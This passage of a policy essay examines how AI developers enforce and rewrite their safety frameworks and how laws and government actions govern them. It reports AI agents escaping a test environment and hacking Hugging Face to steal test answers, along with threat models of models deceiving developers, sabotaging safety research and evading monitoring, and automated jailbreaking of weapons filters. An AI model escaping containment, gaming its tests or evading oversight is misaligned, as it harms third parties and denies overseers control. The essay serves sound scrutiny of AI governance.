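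They disagree mostly about how much safety work remains. Six weeks is long enough to improve a classifier, tighten access to model weights or repeat a rushed evaluation. But if Lifland is right that nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system, a six-week delay will make almost no difference to the largest risk, however much it hurts Anthropic.

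## How companies police and rewrite their own policies

Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November, although its policy would have allowed it to continue. If a company broke its policy to meet a launch date, an employee would probably be the first to notice. Whether anything changed would then depend on whom the employee could tell and what those people were required to do about it.

### Reporting a breach from the inside

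Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves true, and keep a record. Staff can send a report either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. They need that choice because the officer approves decisions about models, and a report may well concern one of them. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. The RSP has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive.

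A separate policy explains how the reports work. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that Anthropic used an outside service called NAVEX for anonymous reports. The channel also seemed to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations. But AIWI stressed that the policy covered only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not yet made public. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a new version of the policy with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because so much of the RSP is open to interpretation that an employee may not know whether there is anything to report.

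Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports against retaliation, and some laws now protect them too. The company says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise it, to discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Any contract it offers with such a clause must leave the person free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The promise doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so a former employee could be free to call a model unsafe but unable to publish the test results that show it.

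Anthropic's Board receives quarterly updates on all reports of suspected breaches, including those that investigators rejected, so managers can't hide a complaint by dismissing it. The company must tell the Board promptly only when it confirms a report and finds that the breach involves a material safety risk. In that case it can also choose to tell the public.

The people who classify a breach also decide, in effect, how soon the Board learns of it. Suppose a Fenwick engineer notices on June 3 that the final version of the water-plant model never got the retest that company policy requires. She reports it the same day, and the investigators confirm it. If they call the risk material, the Board hears promptly, but if they call it minor, the Board may not hear until its next quarterly update, perhaps in September, after customers have used the model all summer.

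### Checks that don't depend on a complaint

Anthropic has several other ways to find breaches:

| Check | What sets it in motion | What it can detect | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees | Completion of a report | False statements, missing evidence, misleading redactions | Any change to the report or the release |
| Account of changed safeguards | Each new Risk Report | Safeguards that differed from the company's earlier description | A return to the earlier safeguards |
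| Internal review of how staff carry out the policy | Regular, with no stated interval | Missed steps and unclear rules | Publication |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | Failure to follow the main procedural commitments | A different decision, or publication |

The outside review is the only one of these checks that does not rely on Anthropic's own staff, but Anthropic limits it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find a breach if the chief executive approved a Risk Report without seeing the internal criticism, but not if the chief executive read the criticism and ignored it, even if the criticism was right.

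Anthropic does not appear to have published any such review. The promise to commission one predates the 2026 rewrite, so at least one should have taken place by now, but the company's page of policy updates mentions none. The closest it lists is Anthropic's own review of October 2024, which found the late evaluation and three other shortfalls. Anthropic could confirm that a commissioned review took place by publishing the reviewer's name, the date and a list of the commitments examined.

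Self-disclosure has revealed more, such as the August Risk Report's account of the missing filters on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems, according to The Next Web. It redacted another incident in the Risk Report. Anthropic had asked Claude to review the report, and Claude judged that the incident was important and that the company could publish it in some form. At least 200 employees can presumably read about the incident, but everyone else has to trust that the redaction is justified.

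The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. thezvi thought the Trust should at least ask for one next time. The power is new, and a request would show that the Trust intends to use it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets any employee report a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate and to correct violations it confirms. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has the AGI Safety Council periodically review how the company carries out its policy. Both companies describe these checks in much less detail than Anthropic does. But a detailed promise of outside review provides little more assurance than a vague one if nobody outside the company can see the result.

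### A disputed deadline

The best-documented accusation of a breach came from outside the company. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline for publishing a discussion of a risky internal model. Version 3.0 of the policy already included that deadline. Staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the system card came out on April 7.

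The date of Anthropic's determination is not public, so an outsider can't tell from the public dates whether the discussion was late. It was due on March 26 and came twelve days late if Anthropic made the determination on the first day, but it met the deadline if the determination came on March 8 or later.

The post also raises a point that came from Claude Opus during the writing. Anthropic had given the model to a small set of customers through a limited research programme before the announcement. If that counted as a public deployment, the company should have published its discussion immediately, without the 30-day allowance. Whether it counted depends on the meaning of "publicly deploy", which is a judgment call for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

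A twelve-day delay in publishing, if it happened, would be a small breach. Anthropic could make the rule easy to check by recording the date of each determination in the system card.

### How a policy changes

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can object, but the policy gives it no veto. Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice of a change, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

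Anthropic now amends its policy more often. The first version lasted almost thirteen months, but in 2026 the company issued five versions in 134 days, from 3.0 on February 24 to 3.4 on July 8. Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust the power to request reviews.

A company can publish a list of changes to its policy and still leave out an important one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before any of its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned this promise. The public page of updates did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page discussed it. The page's entry for March 2025 still mentions a new commitment to reconsider thresholds but omits the one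 it replaced. Anthropic does explain the change in the policy's own changelog, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so having to define the next level in advance would add needless complexity.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the leadership, which decides. So at both companies, the executives the policy is supposed to restrain play a large part in rewriting it.

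### May 2025: which thieves count

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote about which would-be thieves of the model's weights the company had to be able to stop. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

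Anthropic defended the change by pointing to the threats that ASL-3 was meant to address. It worried that many people would use a model without filters to make known weapons, but thought this was more likely to happen through a general way around the filters than through theft of the model. Few employees had the skill to steal it, so protecting against them would not reduce the risk much. For automated research, the company feared that an AI system would sabotage its work from the inside, which could happen without any theft.

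This reasonably explains which attack is likelier. It is less convincing about how much harm one employee could do, because a thief can copy stolen weights any number of times. If one engineer posted them online, everyone who downloaded them would have an unfiltered model, and Anthropic could not fix that by improving its filter.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic adviser who later led the 2026 rewrite, has acknowledged that people inside the company disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time the company had. This suggests that Anthropic's schedule, as well as the threat, influenced whom the standard was meant to stop.

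Anthropic's internal checks could not have caught a company removing a requirement it was about to breach. Suppose the policy of a hypothetical company, Fenwick, requires it to protect its model weights from all its own engineers. A week before launch, the security team finds that fifteen engineers could copy them. Fenwick's Board approves a footnote that excludes engineers from the people the weights must be protected against, so the company complies with its policy on launch day. An employee who reports a breach will be told that there isn't one, and someone reviewing the process will find that the Board followed the correct voting procedure.

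It would help to require 30 days' notice before weaker requirements take effect. Under that rule, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have come into force on June 13, 2025, three weeks after Opus 4's release. Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard, delay the model, or explain publicly why it was doing neither.

### February 2026: plans, recommendations and goals

The May 2025 amendment changed one footnote. Version 3.0 changed what kind of document the RSP is. Version 2.2 had begun by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

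| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model, and share policy ideas with governments | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security that would probably have to stop state-level thieves |
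| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Pursue security research, fuller monitoring, better testing of safeguards and alignment assessments | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

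The two columns are similar in the first row and very different in the last. For known weapons, Anthropic expects its own plan to meet the recommendation, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but makes no promise about how safe the result will be.

The rewrite also removed Anthropic's duty to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. The case had to explain how the company had dealt with the risk from misaligned models. The new policy recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind at the automated research threshold, but does not commit Anthropic to making one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's Risk Reports may still include some of the same analysis.

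These changes also leave employees less to report. Under version 2.2, an employee who found that a required safeguard didn't work could cite the requirement. Version 3.0 mostly requires Anthropic to give reasons, so an employee who thinks the reasons are weak hasn't necessarily found a breach.

### The argument over the rewrite

Karnofsky had pressed for the change for about a year and defends nearly all of it. He helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He thinks a policy can push a company to act even if it can be broken, because the company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own public standard.

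Karnofsky thinks the later levels of the old policy had stopped working in this way. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then need security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. ASL-3 had been a hard but reachable target, and teams across the company had worked towards it. For ASL-4, he writes, the company could either attempt long shots that would probably waste effort or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

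As a related reason for the rewrite, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

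Karnofsky also thinks strict promises can do harm when the people who write them misjudge the future. Staff may spend months on a requirement that no longer matters, or satisfy the wording of a requirement while ignoring its purpose. He concedes that many people believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Karnofsky's explanation of why ASL-4 failed to motivate people is persuasive, since a team can't plan how to reach a target it considers impossible. But the same facts can support the old policy. That policy was meant to keep a company from building models it could not protect, and Anthropic dropped the rule as it came to expect such models. His case therefore rests on his further claim that a pause by one company would do little good. While the evidence of danger is ambiguous, he expects others to see a false alarm and carry on.

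Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would give the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in exchange.

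In 2023 the escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it gave up less in the rewrite than it seemed to. They still wanted firmer promises in return, such as minimum staffing or spending on the new safety goals, or the Board's approval before the release of very capable models.

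In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He accepts that nobody can know every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign if a company can't name any. He thinks Anthropic could keep all its current commitments and still have almost no meaningful limits on what it releases.

This complaint predates version 3.0. In October 2024, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that it is hard to specify safeguards years ahead, but pointed out that procedure becomes very important without those specifications. Anthropic's procedure was essentially a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The post called for strong outside auditing and asked whether the policy would be good enough if another laboratory adopted it. If that laboratory's chief executive thought talk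 of AI catastrophe was nonsense, a rule that named the required safeguards would still oblige the laboratory to build them, while a rule that asked for a strong argument would let the chief executive approve a weak one.

A company still has some reason to keep a promise it can amend, because breaking or changing it in public is unpleasant. But the critics are right that embarrassment is least likely to be enough when it is most needed, since it is roughly the same whether keeping the promise is easy or would halt the company for two years. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he dislikes rules that make every change hard. Anthropic could come closer to what he wants by letting improvements take effect at once while requiring the Trust's approval for any change that weakens a commitment.

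### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In place of the old promises about future safeguards, Anthropic now publishes a list of dated goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals that it will grade openly, as distinct from hard commitments. The RSP does not require the Board to approve changes to them. Anthropic (2026) had updated the list through October 19, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can compare what the company planned with what it did:

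| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met; two projects under way by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on how keeping customers' data could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met, by Anthropic's account of July 8 |
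| List what a highly secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly" met, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Make checks on Claude's training and behaviour more systematic | October 1, 2026 | Partly met; retired on October 19 |
| Find ways around the weapons filters better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
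| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Strengthen security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due; widened in October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | New in October; not yet due |
| Propose ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New in October; not yet due |

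The clearest success is in automating the search for ways around the filters. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best submissions from its bug bounties, in which outsiders earn rewards for defeating the biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The goal was measurable, the comparison was fair, and Anthropic reached the goal almost three months early. The result is also slightly alarming, because an attacker who built a similar system might find ways around the filters just as quickly.

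The retired goal is harder to assess. It concerned Claude's constitution, a published document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The company kept the document current and made wider use of methods that examine the model's internal workings, but it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking training data against the constitution, because these checks found nothing that other reviews had missed.

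Stopping a check that finds nothing can be a sensible way to save staff time. But the goal was to catch serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result might mean that the data was fine or that Claude was a poor judge of it. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic retired the goal 22 days before it determined that it had met the automated research threshold, and its policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among its plans for that threshold. Anthropic has promised to publish more about its thinking on alignment goals, but the roadmap still has no dated goal for alignment.

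The RSP says Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. The company explained that it moved the date for the secure research environment by four and a half months to concentrate on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. That may well be right, but an outsider can't tell a change of priorities from a failure to keep up, because the company would publish a new date and a short explanation in either case.

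AI has also progressed faster than part of the schedule allowed for. In its roadmap, Anthropic treated early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for automated research on the scale of the threshold, and it hoped to have finished most of its goals by then. It made its determination on November 10, 52 days before the target date for monitoring all critical development work.

### How outsiders grade the policies

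Anthropic grades its own roadmap, but outsiders have also compared companies' policies. The most detailed grading, from December 2025, covered the twelve companies that had published a policy. The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on the standard used in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

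The median company scored 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest score any of the twelve had achieved, and existing policies fell well short of that. This second comparison is more useful because a company can't easily claim that a practice is impossible when a competitor already follows it, whereas it can object that nuclear power is a poor model for software.

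The researchers graded what companies had written, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company has taken 18% of the precautions it needs. A company could score badly despite strong safeguards if its policy was short, or score well with a long policy that nobody follows. The grades also came before Anthropic's rewrite and can't show how well any company has carried out its policy since.

### Whether publicity has changed anything

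Public attention has changed the wording of policies. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy after 37 days because readers had found two passages unclear. One defined the automated research threshold. The other left doubt about whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and the company confirmed that it could.

Criticism may also have changed oversight. In March 2026 Williams and Freund complained that independent review of Risk Reports was required only under narrow conditions. On April 29 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand a review at any time. The company had already said it was working towards more outside review, so the criticism may only have sped up the change.

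The evidence about safeguards comes mostly from Anthropic, which says its RSP led it to build filters against weapons misuse. Karnofsky agrees but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and that doubt makes his account more credible than a simple claim of success.

Publicity has been least effective at holding companies to promises that are hard to keep. Anthropic knew that dropping its implied promise to pause would upset people, but it did so anyway, published its reasons and accepted the criticism. There is no clear public case in which outside scrutiny led a frontier developer to keep a burdensome safety commitment it wanted to abandon.

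## What the law enforces

For most of their history, responsible scaling policies had no legal force. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework and, in different ways, to follow it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks as standard practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

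New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought its obligations were too broad and vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

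The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the framework duty and the penalties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
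| What they must publish | The framework, a report with each new model, and any important change to the framework with a reason | The framework and other risk documents | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk; the regulator gets fuller versions |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to; the Act separately requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk |
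| Must outsiders evaluate the model? | No, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | No | Usually, under the code, with exceptions for models no riskier than one already assessed and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Who enforces the law | The attorney general only | The Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
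| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

A summary by the law firm Davis Polk describes the New York duty to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the penalty cap. When Hochul announced her agreement with the legislature in December 2025, she described a higher cap of $3 million for repeat violations.

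SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risk from models it uses internally. The law doesn't set any thresholds. A company must also describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. In the report it publishes with a new model, it could apparently write that no outside evaluator took part.

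Some of the duties go further than the companies' own policies. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and suspected violations, and send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an executive accused in them. That partly fills a gap in Anthropic's RSP, which has no special rule for reports about the chief executive. Safety staff can also report directly to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

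A company can partly choose which of its documents becomes binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe the RSP as voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves a similar purpose. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, but a promise that appears only in the RSP may be unenforceable under that duty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

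Federal law could still displace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. In mid-November 2026 a comprehensive AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

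### One breach under each law

Suppose Fenwick has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model large enough to be covered by all three laws. It has promised in its framework that an outside evaluator will test the final version of every model for ten business days before release. In March 2027 a rival is about to launch, so Fenwick releases its model after four days of testing.

Fenwick has violated California's SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million, an amount Fenwick earns in less than five hours. If Fenwick's report on the model states that the company followed its framework, that is a second violation, unless Fenwick made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. SB 53 doesn't provide for an order requiring Fenwick to withdraw the model or finish the test.

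Fenwick has broken the same kind of promise in New York. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules, so it might eventually define what a company must do before calling an evaluation complete. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power.

In the EU, Fenwick's ten-day promise would matter less than whether its testing was adequate. Ten business days is half the code's usual period, so even a company that kept the promise might have to explain why ten days was enough. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and require better safeguards. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine would be about $60 million.

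Someone still has to discover the breach. The evaluator knows it had only four days, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from saying so. SB 53 protects Fenwick's safety staff if they report the problem, but gives no similar protection to an outside evaluator's staff.

### A framework the company can rewrite

Fenwick could have avoided the California case by changing its promise first. If it had amended its framework on February 20 to require "an evaluation of appropriate length" and released the model on March 1 after the same four days of testing, it would have had a good argument that it complied.

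SB 53 requires Fenwick to publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not see either until March 22, three weeks after the launch. The report released with the model must summarise what Fenwick did to fulfil its framework, so a careful reader might notice the amendment sooner. But the law gives nobody the power to reject the justification. New York's law has much the same weakness, because it also enforces the framework that the company wrote.

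Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety commitments gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises ten days of testing risks a penalty if it stops after nine, while a company that promises "appropriate" testing is much harder to catch in a violation. Vague wording may therefore lower a company's legal risk while making its framework less useful to the public.

Legislators had a good reason to let companies write the rules, because nobody knew enough to write lasting ones. Anthropic changed the wording of its automated research threshold three times in 2026, and if California had fixed a threshold by law in 2025, it would probably be out of date already. Companies can also tighten their frameworks without waiting for a legislature.

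The EU tries to keep that flexibility without accepting whatever framework a company writes. Under the AI Act, the Commission can find that a company has failed to reduce systemic risk even if it fully followed its own framework. This is a better arrangement if the AI Office has enough expertise to disagree with the companies. The office has had the power to fine them for only four months.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

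The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required.

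These safeguards protect against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI answered that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

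OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and it explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to carry out a plan. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy, the cautious choice was to apply the safeguards.

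The law's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements that it complied, even if its interpretation was wrong. But the exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework itself, so a court that accepted the Midas Project's reading could find a violation without finding that OpenAI had misled anyone.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53, against OpenAI or anyone else, had become public by early December 2026. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual reports that combine and anonymise the safety incidents and employee reports they have reviewed.

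### Lawsuits under older laws

State officials have moved faster with laws that predate frontier AI. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, with claims including consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Many more states got involved after the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with its usual misuse filters off. An agent escaped the test environment through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to its own test. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also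 told it to stop all evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were safe to run.

That last demand conflicts with the way companies test capability thresholds. If OpenAI stopped these tests, it would know less about what its models could do to somebody else's network. The attorneys general were right that the test environment failed, but the remedy is better isolation and monitoring. If every realistic hacking test carried a legal risk, companies might run weaker ones.

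By early September, California was investigating the breach too. At the end of that month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was looking closely at Anthropic as well (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem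 every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If a state with subpoena power has trouble getting a full list of incidents, a member of the public is unlikely to notice when a system card omits one.

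The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. These older laws let the state ask for money and for an order to stop the dangerous testing. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

SB 53's reporting rules may not clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. A company must report a loss of control within 15 days only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach apparently caused neither. The law also covers other incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But that deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the breach met each of these conditions. California could fix this by requiring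 companies to report any serious escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt.

OpenAI has another set of obligations that it can't rewrite alone. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. A signed agreement with the state is harder to change before a launch than a company's own framework, but California got this one only because OpenAI needed its approval for the restructuring.

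### The federal government's power to stop a release

State law holds developers to their published promises but rarely stops a model. The federal government stopped one in June 2026 without publishing the level of danger that would justify it.

Early that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The order also set out plans for a government benchmark to judge when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

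On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can affect a company's domestic service because export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic presumably could not exclude every foreign user quickly enough to keep the models available to everyone else.

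An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export-control law is a strained basis for this. The government's theory seemed to depend on what foreigners might get the model to produce in future, but the export bureau had earlier said that such potential access doesn't count as releasing technology. The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created an entry for model weights.

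Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one without it. A company would still have strong reasons to comply with a system that lacked that authority. If its model will lead the market for only three months, a court victory in the fourth month is worth little. The government may also be a customer, and it can investigate the company or restrict its exports.

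For this reason, several analysts call the result licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation read the order this way from the start and, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), took the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but chose not to publish it.

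The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in mid-October. He points out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for outside evaluation because the UK AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. A secret rule that delayed the institute's access would remove one of the few evaluators with the staff and standing to test those models.

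Without a published threshold, Fenwick can't tell before it trains a model whether the government will let it sell the result. It might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then learn that its model is too good at finding security flaws. It also has no standard to cite if the government blocks its model but allows a rival's.

The public can't tell whether the government acted because of danger or for some other reason. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suspects that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. A published threshold and test result would make that suspicion much easier to confirm or dismiss.

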